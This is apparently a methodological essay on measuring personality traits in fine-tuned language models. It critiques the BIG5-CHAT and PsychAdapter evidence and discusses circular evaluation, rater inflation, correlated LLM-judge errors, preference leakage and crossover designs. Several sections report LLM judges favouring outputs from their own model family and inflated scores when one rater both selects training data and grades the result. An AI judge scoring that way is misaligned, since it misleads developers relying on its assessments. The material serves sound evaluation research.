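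But this leaves no evidence that the classifier works outside Facebook posts, including on the dialogue that the fine-tuned models write. The failed test on essays is not a reason to dismiss the classifier, but explaining the failure does not validate it.

### Where the evidence stops for the fine-tuned models

Most readers of the paper would want to use the fine-tuned models, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Li and colleagues gave them two questionnaires, the 44-question BFI and a 120-question version of the IPIP-NEO. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 5, once when instructed to be high in a trait and once when instructed to be low. The table shows the average gap between the high and low scores.

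| Questionnaire and model | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 8B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| BFI, Llama 3 70B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 70B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues find no substantial difference between SFT and DPO here. They then had the models reply to new SODA scenarios and scored the replies with the RoBERTa classifier. This time DPO did significantly better than SFT, and SFT did about as well as prompting alone.

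The two results don't strictly contradict each other. With prompting alone, the 70B model already averaged 5.0 out of 5 on the BFI for high traits, so DPO could not raise that score. A questionnaire also measures how a model describes itself, and DPO may have changed how the model talks to other people without changing its self-description.

Inflation could produce the same pattern. DPO trained the models on the contrast between replies labeled high and low on a trait, including any systematic error in those labels. The classifier learned from the same labels, so it would score DPO models higher for exaggerating that error as well as for expressing more of the trait. The paper interprets DPO's higher score as greater "psycholinguistic richness", but the classifier predicts trait levels and does not measure richness.

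SFT did not beat prompting, which suggests that any inflation was limited. SFT also trained on text that the generators had steered, so it should have beaten prompting if that text contained many cues that raised the classifier's score without expressing the trait. DPO could still have amplified cues that SFT copied only weakly.

DPO also changed abilities unrelated to personality. With high neuroticism, the 70B model solved 15.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after DPO and 76.0 per cent after SFT. The untuned model solved 80.6 per cent without any personality instruction and 26.0 per cent when told to be neurotic, so DPO wasn't the only cause. The drop still matters to a developer who would choose DPO for its classifier score.

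Human ratings of the fine-tuned models' replies could have settled whether DPO's lead was real, but the paper reports none. Its two human studies covered the generators' posts and the dialogues in the dataset. Good training data makes a good model more likely, but the students never read the fine-tuned models' replies, so their preferences can't be applied to those models.

Li and colleagues also tried prompts containing adjectives such as "talkative" and "assertive". With these prompts, the 70B model scored 5.0 on the BFI for high traits and 1.0 for low ones, better than with either kind of training. They excluded these prompts from the comparison because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires. This was sensible, but it means the paper's claim to outperform prompting applies only to the plainer prompts. They raise no similar concern about circularity with the classifier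 and the generators.

### Where the labels came from

Li and colleagues say that each Facebook post is paired with its author's Big Five scores, which suggests that the people who wrote the posts completed a questionnaire. But the paper cites *PsychAdapter* as the source of the dataset, and *PsychAdapter* describes its labels quite differently.

PsychAdapter is a small addition to a language model that lets a user set the Big Five as five numbers. Training it required a personality score for every message, but people complete questionnaires about themselves, not about single messages. So the researchers built a rater much like the one by Park and colleagues, a linear model that predicts a person's questionnaire scores by adding up weights for 2,000 topics. They applied the same weights to single messages to get each message's "estimated" score. The labels therefore come from a text model,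 which the paper describes as a "teacher" for the text generator.

It remains unclear whether BIG5-CHAT's labels were made this way, because the datasets do not match. *PsychAdapter* lists 681,288 blog posts and 500,000 tweets as its training text, but no Facebook posts. Li and colleagues also report a median age of 22 for the people who wrote the posts they used, which suggests that their dataset had some information about real participants.

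Other details also suggest that the labels were estimated. A figure caption in *PsychAdapter* refers to "PsychGenerator output", so PsychGenerator was probably an earlier name for the same project, perhaps with an earlier corpus. Even if that corpus came from Facebook users who had completed questionnaires, the researchers would have had the same reason to estimate a separate score for each message.

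The classifier's accuracy is also suspiciously high for questionnaire labels. Park and colleagues' Facebook rater used about 4,100 words per person, and its scores correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.42. If scores are normally distributed, a rater with that correlation would correctly separate the top third of people from the bottom third about 69 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues' classifier was 93.4 per cent accurate for extraversion from single posts. That accuracy would require a correlation with the labels of roughly 0.87 if the test set included only the top and bottom thirds, and about 0.98 if it included all posts.

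The classifier may instead have recognised people whose posts were in both the training and test sets, which is also a risk in Maharjan and colleagues' study. But it is hard to see how it could do so reliably from a few words about a music festival. If a text model assigned the labels, everything that determined each label is in the post, so high accuracy is to be expected.

The two papers together don't establish where the labels came from. The labels seem more likely to have come from a text model's estimates, so an auditor should write "unclear, probably text-model estimates" in the role table.

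Anyone with the 846,304 posts could probably determine in an afternoon whether the scores came from questionnaires or a text model. If they came from questionnaires, all posts by one person would have the same five numbers, so the same sets would recur throughout the file. If a text model scored each message, most posts would have their own set, and two people who both wrote only "happy birthday mum" would get identical scores. *PsychAdapter*'s model card links to a released training dataset, but checking that file would settle the question for BIG5-CHAT only if it contains the same posts.

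### What 93.8 per cent means if the labels are estimates

If a text model supplied the labels, the 93.8 per cent figure measures how well RoBERTa reproduces that model's scores, not how often it is right about a person's personality.

RoBERTa's correlation with questionnaire scores could be much lower than its correlation with the labels. Suppose RoBERTa correlates with the labels at 0.87 and the labels correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.42. If RoBERTa differs from the labels only in ways unrelated to personality, it correlates with the questionnaire at 0.87 × 0.42, or about 0.37. The true figure is probably lower, because the 0.42 was measured on thousands of words per person, while the median tweet in *PsychAdapter* has 12 words.

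A model that adds up topics also scores some short texts wrongly. A positive weight for parties may be reasonable over a person's whole history, but in a single message it can raise the extraversion score of "I left the party early because I hate crowds". RoBERTa could infer from the rest of the sentence that the writer dislikes parties, but training would penalise it for departing from the label.

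The generators would inherit the same mistakes, since they were trained on posts that the earlier model had placed in the top or bottom third. The earlier model would then be the rater that selected the data, and RoBERTa would be a close imitation of it. The two would be more closely related than raters trained separately on people's questionnaire answers, though this still wouldn't amount to reusing one filter on the dialogues.

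Li and colleagues' word counts offer only limited reassurance. The researchers compared the dialogues with earlier findings on personality and language and found, for example, that high-extraversion replies contained nearly four times as many words about friends as low-extraversion replies. A program counted the words, so RoBERTa had no influence on the result. But if a topic model assigned the labels, it would have selected for word differences like these.

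The human preferences are better evidence, because the students judged the texts without using the labels. They suggest that the generators learned something readers recognise as personality, wherever the scores came from. It is unknown how much of RoBERTa's score depends on this and how much on leftover topic cues.

### PsychAdapter's check with expert raters

*PsychAdapter* is more open about its labels being estimates, and its human raters had more relevant training. The 2026 journal version reports that expert raters matched the generated text to the intended level with 87.3 per cent accuracy for the Big Five and 96.7 per cent for depression and life satisfaction.

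For each Big Five trait, the model wrote five short texts at three standard deviations below the average, five at the average, and five at three standard deviations above it. Two personality psychologists with doctorates read the three groups in random order and decided which was low, neutral, and high in the trait. They did this ten times per trait, with newly generated texts each time. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

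When every text began with "I like to", accuracy rose to 91.0 per cent. Weighted kappa, which penalises confusing low with high more than confusing low with neutral, rose from 0.67 to 0.85. The opening words probably helped because they made the model name an activity. Its high-extraversion texts then mentioned drinking with friends, and its low-extraversion texts mentioned reading and computer games.

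This check addresses the problem of inherited labels. The psychologists had no access to the linear model's scores, so they could not rate a text highly merely for agreeing with them. A classifier trained on PsychAdapter's own estimated labels might have given a higher but less informative result.

The task was easier than the figure of 87.3 per cent may suggest. In a normal distribution, only about one case in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. The raters also had five texts at each level and could compare the three groups directly. Vanderbilt University's *Today's AI talks like nobody. New research gives it real personality* (2026) rounds the results to 87 and 97 per cent and presents them as confirmation that the language fits. A reader who sees only those numbers could think that experts can identify a personality from a single ordinary sentence.

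The researchers also tested five levels instead of three, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater. With Gemma 2B as the base model, Claude identified the intended level 73.0 per cent of the time without the opening words and 77.0 per cent with them, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. They justified using Claude by its results on the three-level task, where it was right 93.5 per cent of the time and the psychologists 89.2 per cent, averaged over texts with and without the opening words. Claude also agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using Claude to rate extreme texts, but nobody checked its ratings of the intermediate levels against an expert's.

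The psychologists' result can't replace the missing human test of BIG5-CHAT's fine-tuned models. The psychologists read groups of posts that a different model generated at settings three standard deviations from the mean. BIG5-CHAT's models write single replies in a conversation, and they learned from generators trained on the top and bottom thirds of posts. On a normal distribution, the average post in the top third is only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, so readers might find the trait considerably harder to recognise.

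## Measuring the inflation with an independent automatic rater

A simple way to look for inflation is to score the fine-tuned model with a second rater that had no part in selecting the data. BIG5-CHAT's DPO models, for instance, scored higher than its SFT models when rated by a classifier trained on the same labels as the training data. Scoring both sets of models with a rater trained without those labels could have tested whether DPO's lead was real.

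The second rater's score needs careful interpretation because the rater may share some of the first rater's bias, be less accurate, or measure a slightly different trait under the same name.

### What each candidate still shares with the selecting rater

Suppose an LLM judge selected the data. The table lists six candidates for the second measurement, roughly from the closest to the most distant.

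| Second measurement | What it may still share with the selecting judge |
|---|---|
| The same model with a new prompt | Everything except the wording of the rubric |
| Another model from the same developer | Training data, training methods and a taste for the same style |
| Another developer's model | Web text and the stereotypes in it |
| A classifier trained on other people's text | Cues that accompany the trait in most writing, such as talk of parties |
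| A questionnaire that the model answers | The definition of the trait, and sometimes words from the rubric |
| A behavioural task | The definition of the trait, and the judge itself if an LLM scores the task |

Giving the same rater a new prompt is unlikely to make it independent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked eight answers to each medical question, once with five written criteria and once with none. The two conditions agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5 per cent of the time, so removing the rubric reversed only two or three of the 28 pairs in a ranking, on average. Rewording the rubric would probably change even less. A personality rubric may matter more, since "extraverted" needs more explaining than "good".

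Another model from the same developer is only a slightly better choice. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared the support a candidate's answers received from a judge in its own model family with the support they received from other judges. No judge rated its own answers, but judges from every family tested gave extra support to models in their own family. Text from their own family was also easier for judges to predict, with each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this removed 61 per cent of the extra support. A model fine-tuned on one family's text will probably write text that judges from that family can predict easily, so it could receive the same advantage.

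### Judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven families on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Differences in item difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

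The error correlation between two judges is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they make exactly the same ones. From its average, r, Kohli calculated how many independent judges a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Two judges with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.4, so a developer who adds a second judge gains less than half a vote.

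Two other studies applied the same idea to other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open-weight judges to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
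| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The studies disagree about how much a change of developer helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and a new prompt added little compared with a new family. Kohli found almost no difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Changing developer is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that the raters' errors are independent.

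Using a different kind of rater may not establish independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which apply a rubric faster and more cheaply. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and their errors correlated with the other's on six of seven sets of graded ratings. A trait classifier trained on questionnaire labels is probably less similar to an LLM than these models are, so the result suggests a risk for such classifiers but doesn't measure it.

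Unlike personality, most of these tasks have an agreed right answer. The closest evidence on personality comes from the Italian Facebook study, in which GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of users' extraversion agreed closely with each other but poorly with the users' own answers.

A developer can measure the overlap if she has some texts with known trait levels. She subtracts the known level from each rater's score to get its errors, then correlates the selecting rater's errors with those of each candidate. Mistakes in the labels will raise all these correlations, because every rater will seem to be wrong about the same texts, so comparing candidates is more useful than looking at any single correlation. The best candidate is the one whose errors are least like the selecting rater's, provided that it can rate the trait at all.

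The result won't necessarily hold for another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overestimate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if the judge would have made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model separately.

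### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

TRAIT, the multiple-choice test that the researchers used in *Persona Cartography*, needs no rater to score prose. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built it because models refused about half the items in ordinary questionnaires. They used GPT-4 to turn 71 questionnaire statements about the Big Five and three darker traits, such as narcissism, into 8,000 everyday situations, each with two actions typical of high scorers and two typical of low scorers. In one, a user takes walks to clear their head, but the walks become social when friends come along. An introverted model should suggest walking alone, while an extraverted one should suggest continuing to walk with friends.

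Two psychology professionals correctly identified the intended level of an option for 97.5 per cent of 200 TRAIT items. This is good evidence that the options mean what they should, but it also suggests that a model trained to call itself extraverted could easily spot the extraverted option. TRAIT is also less independent of a GPT judge than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the situations and the options. Models' answers are unstable too, since swapping the order of the options changed about a third of the answers to the Big Five items across eight models.

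Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, checked whether their tasks measure personality in people. In each of the 11 tasks, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give away, and then a reason of about 50 words. GPT-5.4 uses both to score the trait from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated with their answers to the matching part of a Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. For the two extraversion tasks, they were 0.53 for sociability and 0.36 for assertiveness.

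They then told 14 models to be high or low in a trait, with a target of 4 or 2 on the five-point scale. Twelve of the models missed the target by more in the tasks than in the questionnaire. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was off by 0.31 points on average in the questionnaire and 0.54 in the tasks. A gain on a questionnaire may therefore overstate the change in a model's behavior, although these models were prompted rather than fine-tuned for the trait.

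The correlations in people are probably somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues revised or replaced tasks over three rounds and kept the ones that reached significance, with only 47 or 94 participants per task. With 94 people, a correlation much below 0.2 can't reach significance, so a task with a weaker true correlation was kept only if its measured correlation came out high by chance. They recommend testing the final tasks on new participants. All the participants answered in Chinese, and a choice that reveals sociability in a person may not reveal it in a language model.

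ActTraitBench also depends on an LLM judge. On 200 responses, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the median human rating 64 per cent of the time and was within one level of it 98.5 per cent of the time. Despite this close agreement, a developer who selected her data with GPT-5.4 would still be scoring her model with the same rater. She could avoid using a rater by comparing the raw numbers before and after training, but the published correlations would not cover that use, because they apply to the judge's score for the number and the reason together.

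Both tests consist of questions about choices, while most personality training changes how a chatbot replies. A chatbot could become much more pleasant to talk to without changing its answers on either test, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that an improvement in its replies isn't real.

### The crossover design

If the developer has a second rater grade the model she has already trained, a lower score could mean that the first rater's score was inflated, or only that the second rater is stricter with that kind of text. A crossover design deals with this by having each rater both select training data and score the models.

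This example uses invented scores from two automatic raters, A and B, which both rate extraversion from 1 to 5. Each rater selects the same number of training replies from the same pool. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the starting model on A's selections and another on B's, with identical settings. Both raters then score both models' replies to the same new prompts.

| Model | Score from Ada | Score from Ben |
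|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Trained on Ada's selections | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Trained on Ben's selections | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Ada scores the model trained on her selections 0.7 points higher than Ben does. Ben scores the model trained on his selections 0.5 points higher than Ada does. These own-rater bonuses average 0.6 points. When the same rater selects the data and grades the model, the gains are 1.6 and 1.5 points, or 1.55 on average. The bonus therefore makes up 39 per cent of the gain measured in a circular evaluation. The other 0.95 points are the average gain when one rater selects and the other grades.

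Averaging the two differences cancels out any tendency of one rater to give higher scores overall. If Ada gave every text 0.3 points more, the first difference would rise to 1.0 and the second would fall to 0.2, but their average would still be 0.6. *CoEval* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to distinguish GPT-4o mini's bias toward models in its own family from its overall harshness.

The developer can calculate the bonus for each of her 200 test prompts and average the results. If the 200 values have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is about 0.07, and the bonus is clearly above zero. This standard error doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, so she needs to repeat the training with a few random seeds to see how much the bonus varies.

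The bonus underestimates inflation when the raters share a bias. In the S = T + B + E model, the raters may have part of their bias in common, and that part raises a model's score whichever rater is used. Suppose Ada and Ben both reward exclamation marks, and this accounts for 0.3 points of every gain. The real gain is then 0.65 points and the inflation 0.9, but the table is the same. If their biases were identical, there would be no bonus, however much inflation there was.

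The estimate can also be too high if the two raters define the trait differently. Ada may score extraversion mainly as sociability and Ben mainly as assertiveness. Each model could then have really improved on the quality its own rater measures, and part of the 0.6 would reflect the difference in definition. The developer can check this by having both raters score sociability and assertiveness separately. If both rate Ada's model as more sociable and Ben's as more assertive, the raters differ over the definition and not over the evidence. The bonus is a minimum estimate of inflation only if both raters define extraversion the same way.

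### Preference leakage as a crossover

*Preference Leakage* tests the same structure, except that the LLMs wrote the training answers instead of selecting them. Li and colleagues had each LLM answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the two LLMs that had written their training answers as judges. To calculate the leakage score, they took each student's win rate under its own LLM, subtracted its win rate under the other LLM, divided the difference by the sum of the two rates, and averaged the results for both students. For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6 per cent means that each wins about 62 per cent of comparisons with its own LLM as judge and 38 per cent with the other.

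| Judge's relation to the LLM that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate model removed little of the bias. Using judges from an older model series removed most of it, but those judges were also weaker, and a judge that can hardly distinguish between the students will show little bias towards any of them.

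The bonus was close to zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3, but between 16 and 28 per cent when either was paired with Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Llama may rate text similarly to each other and differently from Gemini. A developer who ran a crossover with only GPT-4o and Llama would have found almost no bonus and might have concluded that neither was biased. The bonus measures how far two raters differ, so if the first two produce almost none, it is worth adding a third from another family.

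The DPO version of the experiment comes closest to personality selection, because each LLM only chose the better of two responses. The leakage score fell to 5.2 per cent. Li and colleagues credit the training method, because learning from pairs may reduce memorisation. But the LLMs also hadn't written the responses, so the students had less of their style to copy. Either explanation suggests that selection leaks less than writing. The experiment doesn't measure how much a trait rater's selections leak, because the LLMs were judging general quality. Leakage was also higher on subjective questions, so there is reason to expect more of it with personality.

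Rewriting the answers to remove their style before judging cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, but the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent. The flat-tone test therefore probably misses some features that a related judge rewards.

Not every study finds such leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models to act as a dental hygiene coach, using different amounts of data partly written by Claude. If Claude favoured its own influence when judging, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the training set grew. No measure moved in the predicted direction for both models. This is a counterexample, though a weak one if the models had already picked up Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples.

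### Evidence from search engines

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* reports half of a crossover experiment, with human assessors as the second grader. Dietz and colleagues used the LLM rater Umbrela to re-sort the results of 60 search systems, then compared its grades with the human ones. They didn't re-sort the results by the human labels, so the experiment shows how far Umbrela's scores rise above human scores but can't give an average bonus across the two graders.

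A developer choosing between two models may care less about Umbrela's inflated scores than about the effect on comparisons between systems. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 8 per cent of pairs before the re-sorting and in 18 per cent afterwards. Circular grading can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model as well as to overestimate its quality.

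One of the original systems already contained an LLM evaluator. It scored 0.81 when rated by Umbrela and 0.63 when rated by people, which made it an outlier even before any re-sorting. This suggests that the problem also arises when developers build such a rater into their systems for ordinary reasons.

Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of LLMs for evaluation, or using several and leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system under test. *CoEval* applies a similar rule and takes all its judges from different vendors than the model it tests. In personality training, the judges must also be unrelated to the rater that selected the training data and to any model that wrote it. This rule can't remove errors that judges from different vendors share.

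Li, Walden and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *DoGMaTiQ*, for an automatic system that grades reports. The system withstood a test designed to expose circular judgments when they used a different LLM family and tied each grading question to a source document. They attribute this to the combination of the two measures. The second measure has no obvious equivalent in personality rating, because no document states how extraverted a reply is.

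### Controls for the selection

Any fine-tuning can move a trait score a little, even if nobody selected the data for the trait. The developer can measure this effect by training more models on control sets of the same size. The scores below are again invented, and the starting model again scores 3.0 with both raters.

| Training set | Score from Ada | Score from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 3.1 | 3.1 |
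| Random replies as long as Ada's selections | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies that Ada scored highest for an unrelated trait | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Replies that Ada scored highest for extraversion | 4.6 | 3.9 |

To isolate the effect of the training itself, the developer picks one of the eight replies to each prompt at random and trains as usual. Here, that raises the score by 0.1 points with both raters, so nearly all of Ada's 1.6-point gain depends on which replies she chose.

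The length control measures the effect of length and whatever usually comes with it. For each reply that Ada selected, the developer generates a new batch of replies to the same prompt and takes the one closest in length, whatever its score. Compared with using random replies, this raises the score from Ada by 0.4 points and the score from Ben by 0.2. The developer shouldn't count all of that as inflation, since longer replies may be more talkative in a sense that people would recognise.

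The unrelated-trait control isolates the effect of features that Ada scores highly for any trait, such as emphatic wording. The developer uses Ada to select data for another trait, then scores the resulting model for extraversion. In the table, Ada's extraversion score is 0.3 points higher than in the random control, while Ben's is no higher. This suggests that Ada favors some features regardless of the trait being rated.

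Another Big Five trait may be a poor choice for this control. Among the participants in ActTraitBench, extraversion correlated at 0.39 with conscientiousness and at −0.44 with neuroticism, so selecting for one trait can cause a real change in another. A taste for tradition would probably be a better control.

A trait that a program can count is an even cleaner control. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preventing a model from learning an "evil" persona from its training data. The researchers also wrote every training answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. They used the share of capitals to set both methods to a similar strength, at which the models wrote 55 and 51 per cent of their text in capitals, compared with 99 per cent without either method. GPT-4.1-mini scored evil, and the researchers checked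 its scores with Llama 3.3 70B, but counting capitals required no judge. A personality developer could add a similar marker to check whether two models had learned equally well from their training data before comparing their trait scores.

The effects of the controls overlap, because emphatic replies may also be longer, so the developer can't subtract their sum from her gain. If she can run only one control, selection for an unrelated trait is probably the best choice, because it includes both the effect of the training and the rater's general preferences.

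### When the second rater may simply be worse

Ben's lower score for Ada's model may mean only that Ben is a poor judge of extraversion. A rater that barely responds to the trait will measure a small gain even when the real one is large.

The developer can test it with texts whose trait levels she knows and which neither rater helped to select. For example, she can have people label random replies from the starting model as high or low in extraversion, then compare how far apart each rater scores the two groups.

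Suppose the average gap between the two groups of texts is 1.2 points for both raters. Ben is then as sensitive to extraversion as Ada, so low sensitivity doesn't explain why Ben's scores rose by only 0.9 when Ada's rose by 1.6. If Ben's gap is only 0.7, Ben's scale is compressed. Rescaling Ben's gain gives 0.9 × 1.2/0.7, or about 1.5, so inflation would explain very little of Ada's gain. With 100 texts in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point, each gap has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to tell these two cases apart.

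The gap matters more here than accuracy. Over enough prompts, a rater with noisy but unbiased scores will still get the average gain about right, while one that scores everything near the middle of the scale will consistently understate it. Mistakes in the human labels are less of a problem because they should shrink both raters' gaps in the same proportion.

In the original table, each rater ranks its own model first, and a difference in sensitivity alone can't produce that crossover. Suppose neither rater was biased, but Ben was half as sensitive as Ada and Ben's poorer selections produced half as much real gain. Ada would give Ada's model 4.6 and Ben's model 3.8, and Ben would give them 3.8 and 3.4. The formula would give a bonus of 0.2 even though there was no inflation, but both raters would rank Ada's model first.

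The labelled texts also need to be about as difficult to rate as the replies. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and tested it on statements from a questionnaire it hadn't seen. The classifier told high trait levels from low in 94 per cent of 120 statements, and GPT-4, given no examples, did so in all of them. Almost any rater can pass a test that easy. Student essays are too hard, since even classifiers trained on them do little better than chance. Replies from the starting model are better, and people can label a few hundred of them before the developer trains anything.

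## Checking the result against human judgement

Automatic raters can share a bias even when they come from different developers, so the last check on the extraverted chatbot is to have people read its replies. Human ratings are expensive, so the developer's study will have to be small and can easily miss the problem she is looking for.

### Designing the study

Human raters should read the fine-tuned model's replies alongside the starting model's replies to the same prompts. If they read only the training data, nobody will have read the fine-tuned model's replies, as happened in the human studies of BIG5-CHAT.

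If rater bias is strongest in the highest-scoring replies, a random sample may contain too few of them, so the developer adds replies from the top of the selecting rater's range. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, used a similar method to compare LLM judges with two clinically trained annotators. One type of response, "Endorse", was less common than the others, so the researchers added responses from across one judge's score range. They note that such a sample can test agreement but can't show how common the response is.

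To estimate an average from this kind of sample, the developer has to correct for the oversampling by weighting each group by its share of all replies. Suppose people label 100 replies from the top-scoring fifth and 100 from the rest, and the rater overstates the trait by 22 points in the top group and by 7 in the other. The plain average is 14.5 points. But the top group makes up only a fifth of all replies, so the correct figure is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 7, or 10 points.

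The raters see the replies in random order, without the model's name, the automatic score or the target trait. A rater who knows that the target is extraversion may treat an exclamation mark as evidence of it. Mixing in replies from models trained for other traits makes the target harder to guess. For each reply, the raters choose which of the Big Five stands out most and whether it is high or low, or they answer "can't tell". Wrong answers are also useful, because if most raters choose high agreeableness when the target is extraversion, the automatic rater may have been rewarding friendliness.

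Realism needs a separate question, preferably put to different readers, because text can express a trait strongly and still make little sense. Izawa and colleagues found examples of this with steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activations while it writes. As they steered a model harder towards a defeatist "loser" persona, the trait score of its answers to one question rose from 54 to 96 out of 100, while the coherence score fell from 90 to 37. Readers who gave a single overall rating would have had to weigh the strength of the trait against the loss of coherence.

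At least three people should rate each reply, so that the developer can report how far they agree on each trait separately. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) had people and LLMs score how users behave when they work with an AI system. The human raters agreed fairly well on how specifically users described errors, but hardly at all on how specifically they described the context of a task. An average over both would hide the low agreement on context.

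The form of the question also affects agreement. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), annotators used a four-point scale to say which of two messages was warmer or more competent, and by how much. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.65 on the full scale. It was much higher when the researchers counted only which message each annotator chose. Asking readers to choose between two replies is therefore a good way to compare models, but high agreement on the choice doesn't mean they agree about the size of the difference.

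### How many judgements are enough

Suppose readers find the new model's reply more extraverted than the old one's in 60 per cent of 200 pairs. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 points. The true win rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent, so the developer can say that readers prefer the new model on this question but not by how much. With a win rate of 55 per cent she couldn't even say that, because the interval would reach down to 48. To reduce the margin to 3 points she would need about 1,000 pairs.

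Adding raters reduces the margin of error less than adding pairs does. If three people judge each of the 200 pairs, the developer has 600 votes, but people who read the same pair tend to vote the same way. With a correlation of 0.5 between their votes, the margin is about 5.5 points. If she treated all 600 votes as independent, she would report 3.9 points.

### What recent validations checked

Researchers who use an LLM to score traits now often compare its scores with people's. *PERSONA*, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* and Izawa's steering paper all include this check. So does *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which examines when a model first forms internal representations of traits such as "evil" and "humorous". *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) validated a judge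 that assesses how personas change a model's work, and *The Company You Keep* (2026) validated one that assesses how models respond to users with traits such as Machiavellianism.

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | 200 responses, scored from 1 to 5 | Three experts | Average correlation of 0.91 |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | 100 responses, each sorted into one of two poles or "hard to say" | Four colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers | 73% (76% between people) |
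| Izawa and colleagues | 60 pairs with widely separated trait scores | Three non-native English speakers | 92.8% |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 120 and 190 pairs with widely separated trait scores | Two people | 91% for each person |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | 100 pairs of responses, marked against a checklist | Three annotators | Kappa of 0.60 to 0.70 (0.62 between people) |
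| *The Company You Keep* | 55 responses | Three annotators with relevant expertise | 82.7%, kappa of 0.77 |

*PERSONA* has one of the more thorough designs. For each of ten trait poles, such as outgoing and solitary, the researchers took a model's responses to five questions at four steering strengths. Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated every response without seeing the strength, as did experts who had doctorates in AI and sociology and knew personality psychology. The average score was 3.28 from each judge and 3.29 from the experts, so neither judge was generally too generous.

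The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the responses varied so much. In another of the paper's experiments, with scores from 0 to 100, "outgoing" responses averaged 23 at the lowest steering strength and 98 at the highest. Even a crude judge would rank most of those correctly. The researchers also compared each judge with the average of three experts, which is less noisy than one person's rating. The experts used the same rubric as the LLM judges, so their agreement shows that both apply it similarly, but ordinary users who have never read it might disagree with both.

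The judge in *Implicit Personality Representations* had an easier task, since it only filtered responses for a later analysis. People saw the intended pole in 79 per cent of the responses it kept, found 15 per cent ambiguous and saw the opposite pole in 6 per cent. The filter also kept 37 per cent of the responses in which people had not seen the intended pole. These figures imply that filtering raised the share of responses in which people saw the intended pole from about 63 per cent of all 100 to 79 per cent of those kept. That is probably enough for an analysis that averages over many responses, but it would be a weak basis for calling any single response brave or cowardly.

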